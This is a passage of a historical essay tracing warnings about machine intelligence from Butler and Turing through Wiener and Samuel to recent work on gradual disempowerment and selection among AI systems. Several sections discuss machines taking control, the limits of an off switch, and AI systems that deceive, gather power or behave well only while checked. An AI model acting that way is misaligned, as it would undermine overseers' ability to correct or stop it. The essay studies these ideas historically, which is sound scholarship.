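# Early warnings about machine intelligence: how they were dismissed, and whether they came back

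## What it means for a warning to be dismissed and to return

Since the 1860s a few writers and scientists have warned that machines might escape human control, pursue the wrong purposes, or take over judgements that people ought to make. The English writer Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in 1863, when the most advanced machines ran on steam. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum made other versions between the late 1940s and the 1970s. Most of their contemporaries answered briefly or not at all. Governments and AI companies now discuss several of the same arguments. The historical question is whether the old warnings came back, or whether later people worked out the same worries for themselves and found the earlier versions afterwards.

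*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in *Science* that May, considered a machine that acts too fast for anyone to step in once it has started. Its users, Wiener wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Four months later Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that learned from its own games, answered him in the same journal. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, arguing that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer (quoted in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). Sixty-five years later the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, quoted Wiener's sentence as having "famously presaged" present concerns about AI. The quotation may not vindicate Wiener, because people quote famous sentences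 to dignify arguments they already had as well as to acknowledge a debt.

### Terms

*Cybernetics* is the study of control, feedback and communication in machines and living things. Wiener chose the name in 1947 and used it as the title of a book in 1948. Feedback means that a system senses the effects of its actions and adjusts, as a thermostat does. A *learning machine* changes how it acts based on past results. Wiener's example in 1960 was a game-playing program that gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. Between games, it works out which weights would have best fitted its wins, then plays with those. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat its programmer at checkers.

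*Superintelligence* means a machine far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Good called it an "ultraintelligent machine". He also named the *intelligence explosion*, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline on the internet forum LessWrong of early arguments, quotes his first description of it, from 1959: a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine".

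*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users actually want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that the system must keep doing so as it becomes more capable, and distinguishes two ways this can fail. People may ask for the wrong thing, or they may ask for the right thing but get a system that pursues something else.

Even a correctly stated aim can go wrong in training, a difficulty that Wiener's sentence about purpose does not cover. Autor and colleagues found this with a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The economists counted a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By that measure, the network did better when they trained it without this weighting and applied the weighting to its predictions afterwards than when they took the obvious course and penalised missed cases 99 times as heavily during training. They argue that the heavy penalty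 inflates every prediction of pneumonia, so learning to tell one X-ray from another reduces the network's total penalty by less.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The two often appear together, but a company could lose control of a trading program and ruin only itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells a well-known story that combines these ideas. Someone programs a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It finds ways to turn sand, water and finally people into paperclips, and nobody is quick or clever enough to stop it.

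### AI's fortunes since 1948

Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out in 1948. In 1956 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon organised a workshop at Dartmouth College and named a new field artificial intelligence. Müller (2022), in *The History of Digital Ethics*, notes that Wiener was warning about AI before it had that name. Researchers were confident, and in 1965 the American researcher Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Results fell well short, and British and American funding agencies cut their support in the 1970s. A second collapse came in the late 1980s, when the market shrank for expert systems, programs that apply rules taken down from human specialists. The field recovered with deep learning, which trains networks of many layers of simple adjustable units on large amounts of data. In 2012 a network from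 the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and money and researchers followed. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and brought the technology to the general public. In 2025 and 2026 companies deployed autonomous agents, systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision.

These swings affect how a warning is received, because a warning about learning machines will seem irrelevant in years when few machines learn. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a mathematical textbook, argues that the advances of the past decade are closer to Wiener's programme of the 1940s than to the Dartmouth one, though it also describes some of his views as incomplete or inaccurate. If this is right, Wiener's warning may have come back largely because machines came to resemble the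 ones he had in mind. Müller defends the more general idea that technology drives ethics. He also holds that many issues in digital ethics are older than computers, and he concedes that the two ideas are in some tension.

### Four fates of a warning

Critics *refute a warning in print* when they state the claim and give reasons against it that a reader can check. They may still be wrong. Samuel did this in his 1960 reply, where he argued that a program can only follow its instructions or rules derived from them. He did it again in a later article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), where he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

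*Ridicule* attacks the person giving a warning, or the warning's tone, without addressing its reasoning. Wiener complained in 1960 that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines. In practice, critics mix ridicule with argument. Years after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a commentary on one of Wiener's papers, that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel followed this remark about Wiener's state of mind with a claim that anyone could dispute on the evidence, that the fears had turned out "largely unjustified" and the computer had done a great deal of good.

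People *ignore* a warning when it reaches them, they are in a position to answer it, and they say nothing. This can be hard to establish. In 1970 Good proposed starting an association to consider the ultraintelligent machine, and he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes the proposal in its timeline but no association that came of it, though the timeline was meant to collect ideas, not organisations. A reader objected in a comment that the timeline left out the sceptics, and that people rarely criticise an idea explicitly until it becomes popular. The objection is fair, because silence in the 1970s may reflect disagreement as well as neglect. Anyone who says that experts ignored a warning therefore needs some sign that they had seen it, such as a review or an invitation to speak.

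Some warnings were *never widely read*. In 1949 the New York Times asked Wiener for an essay on the coming age of machines. The typescript of his essay, *The Machine Age* (1949), lay in the archives of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until December 2012, when Anders Fernstedt, a scholar researching the philosopher Karl Popper, came across it. Nobody can have dismissed the essay in the decades between, because hardly anybody knew it existed.

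A warning is suppressed when someone with power over it, such as a government, an employer or a publisher, keeps it from readers because of what it warns about. The evidence would be a secrecy order, a letter forbidding publication, a withdrawn edition, or a firing that followed a speech. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes nothing of the kind in its account of Wiener's 1949 essay. The editor turned down a first draft and asked for another. He turned that down too, but requested a copy of the first so that he could combine the best of both, and Wiener declined because of the trouble involved. The editor's requests show that he was not trying to keep Wiener from readers. Wiener also had other outlets, and in 1950 he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book on machines and society.

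### Revival, rediscovery and retrospective adoption

A warning's return is a *revival* when people who have read the earlier text build on it. It is a *rediscovery* when people reach the same argument without the earlier text. In *retrospective adoption*, people cite an old warning as an ancestor after the modern argument already exists. The difference affects how much weight a return should carry. If several people reach a conclusion separately, that is some evidence for it, but if they all took it from one book, there is still only one line of reasoning to examine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* gives this as a reason for compiling its timeline, which might help people judge how often others arrive at such ideas independently.

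Publication dates are the first thing to check, because they can rule out a way an idea might have spread. Nobody outside a newspaper office and an archive could have taken an idea from Wiener's 1949 essay before 2012, but its ideas could still spread in other ways. For example, the essay used W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father's wish leads to his son's death, and Wiener used the story again in *Science* in 1960.

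Citations are better evidence if they appear early. A reference in the first full statement of a modern argument suggests that its author worked from the older text, while a reference that appears only in later retellings suggests that the text was adopted afterwards. Letters and drafts from the time can show what someone was reading and when. Memoirs can too, but an author may remember a book as an influence when he actually read it later.

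Small misquotations can also help trace a warning. Wiener wrote of a machine with which "we cannot efficiently interfere"; Autor and colleagues quote this as "interfere effectively". The change may be their own slip, or they may have copied someone else's quotation. If the same wording turned up in an earlier work on AI, it would show one route by which the sentence reached them.

A resemblance between two warnings proves very little, because nearly everyone who writes on the subject draws on the same stories. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in Fortune magazine, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses the story of King Midas to explain alignment. If two authors both warn about careless wishes, one may have read the other, or both may have taken the idea from stories like these.

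Writers often claim that one warning descends from another on no better evidence than this. Freethink states that Wiener's concerns have "no doubt influenced" his successors, but names no one who took them from him. According to Urbanomic's *Machine Decision is Not Final*, his old warnings have been "rearticulated" as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence of what Bostrom had read. A history from the pioneers to the present, such as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's 2023 chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, can establish who came first, but that doesn't show who learned from whom. A search that starts from today's concerns will also mostly find the warnings that came back.

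Retrospective adoption sometimes leaves clear traces. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* compares passages from the 1960 article with themes the forum's members had already discussed, including the hidden complexity of wishes, the subject of an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its author, who was "struck by the strong overlap", had evidently encountered the modern argument before reading Wiener. The post does not establish whether Yudkowsky had read Wiener.

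A warning can also come back in pieces, and by different routes. Wiener's sentence joined a worry about purpose to a worry about time: people could not interfere because the machine's action was "so fast and irrevocable". Autor and colleagues keep the part about purpose but leave out the explanation about speed. The concern about stepping in too late appears in a 2026 scientific report to governments. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the concern is that AI agents act with greater autonomy, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

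### Three levels of influence

*Public attention* is the easiest level to reach, and Wiener had plenty of it. Newspapers ran headlines such as "Machines That Think Held Evil", and U.S. News & World Report asked him in an interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether computers would someday get the upper hand. He answered that there was "definitely" that danger if people did not take a realistic attitude. A warning can be famous and still be dismissed, which is another reason to be careful with the word "forgotten".

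Influence on *research and institutions* means that people receive money, posts or an official mandate to work on the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control and another headed "Defining the system's purpose". Wiener would have recognised both subjects, but the word "purpose" is too common to prove his influence.

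Influence on *decisions by firms or states* means that someone with power acts differently because of the warning, as when a legislature passes a law, a company holds back a product, or an army refuses a weapon. Wiener expected little influence of this kind. In a passage reproduced in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to the world as it was, and could not even choose to suppress it.

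Influence on institutions can be hard to distinguish from influence on decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many co-authors, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. The nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, mandated the series, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. Commissioning a report is a decision by states, but the report obliges none of them to do anything, so it counts here as influence on institutions. Showing that a warning influenced a decision would require minutes, the text of a law or a company's stated reasons, although companies do not always state their real reasons.

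## Samuel Butler and Alan Turing: machines that outgrow their makers, 1863–1951

Samuel Butler was raising sheep in New Zealand when he wrote the oldest warning in this history. He had got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after landing. In late 1862, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a historical chapter on machines and evolution, he published an anonymous dialogue about the book in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the same paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler argued in the letter that people were already building the creature that would succeed mankind as master of the earth.

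Nine years later he expanded the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has abolished its machines. The narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to abolish them. It makes much the same argument as the letter, but develops the parts that the letter covered only briefly.

### How the servant becomes the master

Butler's argument starts from the speed of machines' development. In 1863 he compared the lever, wedge, screw and pulley with the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest steamship of the day, to show how far machines had advanced while plants and animals had barely changed. In his novel *Erewhon*, a fictional writer puts rough numbers on this. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, points to what machines have done in the last thousand, and asks what they will become if the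 world lasts another twenty million. That machines have little consciousness now doesn't reassure him that they will never develop more, since a mollusc doesn't have much either.

Butler argues that machines can evolve even though they don't breed, because people do the breeding for them. He compares them to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. People also do the selecting. An engineer who scraps a poor engine and copies a good one has the same effect on engines as the struggle for existence has on animals.

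Competition keeps people improving machines even after they see where it leads. According to the treatise, anyone who stops encouraging good machines and destroying bad ones is "left behind in the race of competition" and may die as a result. This is the strongest part of Butler's case because it does not require anybody to be foolish. A mill owner could accept the whole treatise and still buy the better loom, since his rivals would buy it whatever he did.

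The treatise argues that people's dependence on machines will enslave them. It estimates that the human race would die out in six weeks if it lost all its tools, clothing and knowledge of mechanics, and notes that many people already spend their whole lives tending machines. It also argues that no moment of alarm will prompt people to rebel, because "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches".

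The weak step in Butler's argument is the one from dependence to subjection. Farmers depend on wheat without being governed by it. For people to end up obeying the machines they need, Butler has to assume that machines will come to regulate themselves, and that self-regulation will do for them what intellect did for people. He asserted this in 1863 based on steam engines and watches, which gave it very little support. A reader could accept his points about speed, selection and competition and still conclude that people would become unable to live without their tools but would not be ruled by them.

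Butler imagines a fairly mild life under the machines. He expects them to treat people as people treat horses and dogs, and thinks mankind may well be better off tame than wild. The machines will have reason to be kind, since they will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. *AI Risk & Opportunity* begins its timeline with Butler's letter, as the first statement of machine intelligence as an existential risk. Butler's machines would keep people alive, so the risk he describes is that people would lose their standing.

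In 1863 Butler proposed destroying every machine at once. If anyone thought this impossible, he added, that only proved "that the mischief is already done". This is clever and a little unfair, because it turns the most obvious objection into evidence for his side. The Erewhonians do carry out the policy after a civil war. After haggling over the cutoff, they get rid of everything invented in the previous 271 years.

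### Extra limbs, and how far Butler was joking

Butler also wrote a strong early reply to his own argument. Another Erewhonian philosopher holds that a machine is just a limb that a person keeps outside the body. A spade, for example, lengthens the forearm of the man digging with it. Other animals have only the limbs attached to their bodies, while people also have detached ones that they can leave in different places and pick up as needed. On this view, machines can no more replace mankind than legs could, and destroying machines would be self-mutilation.

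The reply, which loses the debate in the novel, deals better with rivalry than with dependence, since even a limb that is part of someone can leave him helpless when it fails. Its author admits to one fear, that machines will make life so easy that the human body will degenerate until people are little more than soul and mechanism.

In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalled that a second article of his in The Press had treated machines "from a different point of view" and had contributed to the book, but he no longer had a copy. The article was almost certainly "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night's study"), which appears next to the 1863 letter in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a collection of his New Zealand journalism. In it he tells readers that a previous correspondent, who was in fact Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as living creatures on their way to triumph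 over mankind.

Butler seems not to have meant the warning very seriously. He ended the 1863 letter by offering the whole subject, free of charge, to the local Philosophical Society. When reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters for an attempt to make Darwin look absurd, Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition and hinted that his target was a different book that misused analogy. He was blunter in a letter to Darwin in May 1872. He wrote that he had first developed the idea for fun, with no serious meaning at all, and had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. The book he had hinted at was the *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler.

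That is strong evidence, though he was writing to a man he admired and was anxious not to offend. But he returned to the subject repeatedly between 1863 and 1872, which suggests that he was not merely joking. He was also serious about one line of thought. In the later preface, he says that the view of machines in the second article led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), a theory he believed to be "quite sound". That line of thought began with the idea of machines as limbs, and he made no such claim for the idea of machines as masters.

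Butler probably did not believe his conclusion, so people who laughed at the machine chapters were responding as he intended, though the reviewers misunderstood whom he was mocking. His disbelief does not refute the argument from competition, which has to be judged on its own steps. However, *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists the 1863 letter's "war to the death" as a recommendation without indicating that Butler was a satirist.

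Butler's 1863 letter never disappeared. *Erewhon* carried its argument to a wide public, and his editor Festing Jones reprinted the letter in *The Note-Books of Samuel Butler* in 1912, according to a note in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*. In December 1935 an article in The Press, also headed *Darwin Among the Machines*, described the letter as the most notable thing he had written for the paper. By the mid-twentieth century an educated English reader could mention "the Erewhonians" and expect to be understood. Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing both made use of Butler.

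### What Turing said in 1951

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which could do the work of any other calculating machine if given the right instructions. He broke German ciphers during the Second World War, and from 1948 he worked at the University of Manchester, which had one of the first working computers. In 1951 he twice told an audience that machines might overtake people.

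In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture from about that year, he questioned the common claim that a machine cannot think for you. He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and having a schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings educate it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. The machine would keep indexes of its experiences and look up what had worked before. In this report's terms it is a learning machine, and nearly everything else in the lecture follows from its ability to keep learning.

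Towards the end of his talk, Turing asked listeners to assume that such machines were possible and to consider the consequences. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage, as described in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing mentions Butler's *Erewhon* and predicts the same outcome, but his machines reach it by being cleverer than people. Butler's argument depends on rivalry between mill owners and on people who would starve without their tools, and Turing discusses neither. The mention shows that Turing knew the book and expected his audience to know it, but it would go too far to say that he revived its reasoning.

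The other occasion was a BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", broadcast on 15 May 1951 as one of five by British computer pioneers. In *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, Jones (2004) examined the surviving transcripts and found that the speakers disagreed about the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to perform. Douglas Hartree of Cambridge accepted it and warned listeners not to imagine that the machine was thinking for itself. Max Newman, Turing's senior colleague at Manchester, had reservations, because even a fairly short program can lead to calculations whose course its author cannot predict.

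Turing agreed that a machine does what people order it to do, but he said they may have no idea what the consequences of their orders will be. He thought programming a machine to think would be much like teaching. He expected that by the end of the century it would be very hard to tell from typewritten answers whether a person or a machine was replying.

Turing then turned to the danger. He asked where people would be if machines came to think better than they did. "Even if we could keep the machines in a subservient position," he said, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", people would feel humbled as a species. He left open whether people could use the off switch. He was interested in the blow to human pride, which he thought would come even if the switch worked perfectly. Later writers, including I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, have treated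 the switch as a safety measure and argued about whether it would work. Turing thought the danger would almost certainly arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

### Warning or mockery

By 1949, people already disagreed about how serious Turing was. That June he told The Times that a machine might eventually compete with the human intellect on equal terms, and that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. The British Medical Journal thought he probably did not mean this to be taken too seriously. Dom Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, did take it seriously. In a letter, he urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from the work, and suggested that even materialists would feel they must guard against hostile machines, as the Erewhonians did in Butler's novel. He was using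 the novel against Turing two years before Turing cited it himself. Gonçalves (2023) describes both reactions in *Irony with a Point*.

Scholars are split in the same way. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passages about machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds in them "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though she grants that the humour has a serious edge. Gonçalves thinks both have missed the target of the joke. In his reading, Turing was satirising intellectuals who prized their own cleverness because it gave them standing and power, and he hoped that machines educated by ordinary individuals would reduce that power and distribute it more widely.

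Much of what Turing wrote supports the view that he found the fear funny, or at least not worth arguing against. In a 1948 report he listed people's unwillingness to admit a rival in intellectual power as an objection to machine intelligence, but called it purely emotional and said it did not need refuting. In his 1950 paper he called it the "heads in the sand" objection and suggested that those who felt it needed consolation more than argument. In the 1951 lecture he predicted opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, then said they would have plenty of work trying to understand what the machines were saying.

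But Gonçalves finds the same claim in Turing's lectures and papers from every year between 1947 and 1951, so Turing was probably not just joking. On the radio, he said the prospect was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Speakers on the subject usually ended by reassuring their audience that machines could never imitate some particular human trait. Turing told listeners he could not offer that comfort because he did not believe there was any such limit.

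Turing seems to have meant his forecast that machines would overtake people and might come to run things. But he showed little sign of wanting anyone to stop this, and he proposed no safeguard beyond a passing mention of the power switch. Calling this a warning is a stretch, and those who now quote him as a prophet of danger add an urgency he did not express.

### Who could have heard or read it

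Turing published neither the lecture nor the talk before he died in 1954.

Sources differ even on who heard the lecture. Copeland's edition of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* introduces it as a presentation on The '51 Society, a discussion programme made in Manchester by the BBC's Home Service, with Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi as regular panellists. The catalogue of Turing's papers at King's College, Cambridge, describes the typescript as a lecture to the '51 Society and does not mention a broadcast. Turing's mother, Sara, says in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, a chapter of her memoir of him, that his talk of 15 May was his first broadcast. If she was right, any broadcast of the lecture came later in the year, but her account needs some caution because she left Hartree out of her list of speakers in the May series.

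The lecture was not published until 1959, when she included it in that memoir, from the Cambridge firm Heffers. It was a mother's book about her son, and few people looking for arguments about machines would have thought to open it. *Alan Turing's Scientific Papers*, a list by his biographer Hodges, shows how slowly the lecture was reprinted. The 1992 volume of the *Collected Works* on mechanical intelligence omitted it. A volume of research papers included it in 1999, and Copeland's *The Essential Turing* brought it to a general readership in 2004. The earliest printing of the BBC talk on the list is from 1999.

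The BBC broadcast Turing's talk on the Third Programme, its highbrow station, and repeated it on 3 July. Jones cites a 1949 estimate of around 90,000 listeners for a programme on the station. Academics and artists were overrepresented in its audience. No recording of the talk survives, and the only review Jones could find of any talk in the series was of Turing's.

Martin Armstrong reviewed the talk in The Listener, the BBC's weekly. He said he disliked the idea of a thinking machine, though not out of fear. He thought it rested on a misuse of words, since calling what a machine does "thinking" defines thought as something mechanical. This is a respectable published refutation, but it does not address whether machines could come to control people, which does not depend on whether we call what they do thinking. No reply to that part of the talk has turned up, though with only one review to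 go on, that may not mean much.

For most of the twentieth century, then, hardly anyone read the warning in the lecture. The 1950 paper was easy to find because publishers reprinted it often. Anyone who knew Turing only from that paper would have seen the fear of thinking machines only as an objection he dismissed.

### Competition and dependence since 2023

Later writers mostly followed Turing's argument, in which machines take control through superior intelligence, and Good gave it its best-known form. Fewer took up Butler's argument until recently. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, did so in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

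Hendrycks starts from the general biological result that natural selection acts on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and spreads more or less successfully depending on them. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out similar conditions in 1970, and they don't require genes or living tissue. AI systems come in many versions, and developers build new ones out of old ones, copying those that win customers or battles. Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between armies will therefore favour systems that take over human roles, deceive when it helps them, and gather power. A company that held back out of caution would fall behind one that didn't, much as Butler's reluctant mill owner would.

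Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a philosophical paper. They point out that wolves became selfish and fierce without anyone directing the process, while dogs came from breeders who wanted obedience. They argue that AI developers are more like breeders, because developers look ahead and choose which systems to continue. Even in a ruthless market, customers may pay for docility. Boudry and Friederich concede that systems that went feral, copying themselves without human supervision, would be very dangerous.

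Their reply would have worked against Butler too, since he described people as the breeders of machines. Butler argued that competition takes away the breeder's freedom to choose, and the disagreement today is largely over how much of that freedom is left. Selection will favour docile systems if buyers can tell them from systems that behave well only while someone is checking, but otherwise it will favour any system that appears docile.

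*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that doesn't depend on machines being selfish. Economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also, the paper argues, because these systems can't run without them. Firms need workers, who are also customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over the work, these systems need people less and are under less pressure to look after them.

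Each step can be sensible, and no AI system has to rebel or even malfunction. A firm replaces a department because its competitors have, and a ministry hands a decision to software that decides faster and perhaps better. The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need many workers can use their money to influence the state, and a state that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to resist. People may have little bargaining power left by the time they object.

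Butler would have recognised the slow pace and the absence of any clash in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. The great difference is that he took comfort in machines having to be kind to people because they could not feed or mend themselves, while Kulveit and colleagues begin from the possibility that machines will stop needing people. That possibility also repairs the weak step in Butler's argument. Farmers who depend on wheat are safe because wheat also depends on them, but people who depend on an economy that can do without them are in a much worse position.

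One common reply is that trustworthy AI would prevent all this, since people could ask it to warn them and help them organise. Another is that governments could tax the AI-run economy and share out the proceeds. Kulveit discussed replies like these in his essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He wrote that people he talked to tended to shift the problem from one system to another. When he asked about the economy, they relied on the state to fix it, and when he asked about the state, they relied on something else, often future AI. He is right that a fix for one system can't assume that the others will keep working, but this doesn't show that all of them must fail together. Governments banned child labour while mills were profiting from it by binding every mill at once, which Butler's lone mill owner could not do for himself. It is still unclear whether people will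 act while governments still need them.

The recent work is better described as rediscovery than as descent from Butler, though a letter or an early draft that drew on *Erewhon* would be enough to overturn that. His ideas were certainly available. In 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity* brought him to the attention of people who worry about AI. *The Book of Machines Chapter 8*, a post on the same forum, reproduces the *Erewhon* chapters and expresses amazement that anyone was discussing such things so soon after Darwin. Both are retrospective adoption. Hendrycks, however, builds his case on the general theory of selection, which comes from Darwin by way of Lewontin, and Kulveit and colleagues build theirs on what keeps firms and governments answerable to people. Neither argument needs anything that only Butler could have supplied, and a passing citation of him would not change that.

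## Norbert Wiener's warning and Arthur Samuel's reply, 1949–1964

Norbert Wiener was harder to dismiss than Samuel Butler. He had earned a Harvard doctorate at 18, taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) since 1919, and become famous in 1948 with *Cybernetics*. He could also point to an existing learning machine, Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM.

### Earlier versions, 1949–1952

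Wiener took about ten years to work out exactly what he feared. In the essay he wrote for the New York Times in 1949, which the paper printed in part in 2013, he said that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". He compared learning machines to a genie that will not willingly go back into its bottle and has no reason to be well disposed to us. This version of the danger requires a machine with something like a will, because defying someone involves more than making a mistake.

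In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener put more of the blame on the people who consult the machine. He argued that a machine that learns and makes decisions won't necessarily decide as we would, so anyone who hands it a problem without working out what he wants is throwing away his own responsibility. He thought the same was true of armies, government bureaus and corporations, which also give bad answers to badly put questions.

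By 1952 Wiener had dropped the image of a hostile genie. In a paper on the future of automatic machinery he wrote that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted the sentence in a commentary on that paper and called its conclusion "still valid". The two men therefore agreed in 1952 that machines had no will of their own, so it is odd that Samuel's main charge against Wiener in 1960 was that Wiener believed they did.

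### The argument of 1960

Wiener stated the warning most fully in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959, which he adapted for *Science* the following May. He began by disputing the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put into it. Many people took this assumption to mean that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, and used it to dismiss Butler's prediction that machines would take charge of mankind.

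Wiener answered by pointing to Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted its own weights between games. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, he gave an example in which the weights for command of the board, freedom to move and number of pieces might have been 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4. Samuel chose the factors and the method of adjustment but not the final weights, and a trick that beat the program one day might fail the next.

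Because Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him, Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. That is too strong, since Samuel could stop the program whenever he liked. Wiener also reported in 1964 that Samuel, who by his own account was no expert at checkers, began winning again after a little instruction. In October of that year, Burck wrote in Fortune that the program now beat Samuel consistently, so each may have overtaken the other more than once. The example does show that someone can write a whole program and still be unable to predict what it will do.

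Wiener conceded that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later. But he warned that a machine may finish its task long before anyone has worked out what it was doing, when criticism is too late to matter. He pointed out that this can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its users, as long as it is faster.

An off switch does not remove this difficulty, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient no longer senses where his limbs are. He is strong enough to stay upright, but he falls because he doesn't know that he is falling. In 1951 Turing had mentioned turning off the power "at strategic moments", but he had not asked how anyone would recognise them.

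The last step of Wiener's argument is that when two parties work together and one has only a partial idea of what the other wants, the results will usually disappoint. People can live with this if they can foresee the results and correct them. If they cannot, he argued, they had better get the purpose right before they start.

Here Wiener wrote the sentence that people now quote. In it he worries about a machine's speed and its purpose, and the two worries depend on each other. A badly stated purpose does little harm if the machine is slow and someone is watching it, and a fast machine with the right purpose may be just what its owner wants.

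### Four examples

Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would be used to decide when to launch the missiles. No machine could learn this from experience, because humanity probably wouldn't survive enough nuclear wars for it to learn from. It would have to practise on war games, as officers do, and someone would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might find a policy that won under the rules but destroyed the country.

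The example of the slave is less helpful. Wiener thought that a master could not have what he wanted, a slave who was both intelligent enough to be useful and completely obedient. A clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have managed his duller master. Wiener made the same point in another 1960 text, published in the proceedings of a philosophy conference. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) includes that text among early discussions of whether machines might matter morally. In *Science*, Wiener set aside the cruelty of slavery and discussed only the contradiction between intelligence and obedience. The Greek slave got his way because he had wishes of his own, which a checkers program lacks, so the comparison brings back the will that Wiener had ruled out in 1952.

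The sorcerer's apprentice suits the argument much better. In Goethe's poem, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot remember the words that stop it. The broom isn't malicious and is doing exactly what he told it to do. Wiener added that even if the spell had been somewhere in the master's library, the boy might have drowned while looking it up.

In a single sentence, Wiener describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose customers buy 50,000 bottles a day at 10 cents each, a bottle costs 6 cents to make, and the owner has $500,000 in the bank.

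| Bottles made per day | Profit or loss per day | Days until the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $2,000 profit | never |
| 150,000 | $4,000 loss | 125 |
| 400,000 | $19,000 loss | 26 |

At 150,000 bottles a day, the factory is doing three times as well by the only measure its owner gave it, but it takes in $5,000 a day and spends $9,000. If he looks at his accounts every 30 days, he will have lost $120,000 by the first check, and he can still shut the line down and survive. At 400,000 a day, the same mistake ruins him before he opens the books, because the faster production leaves him less time to find it.

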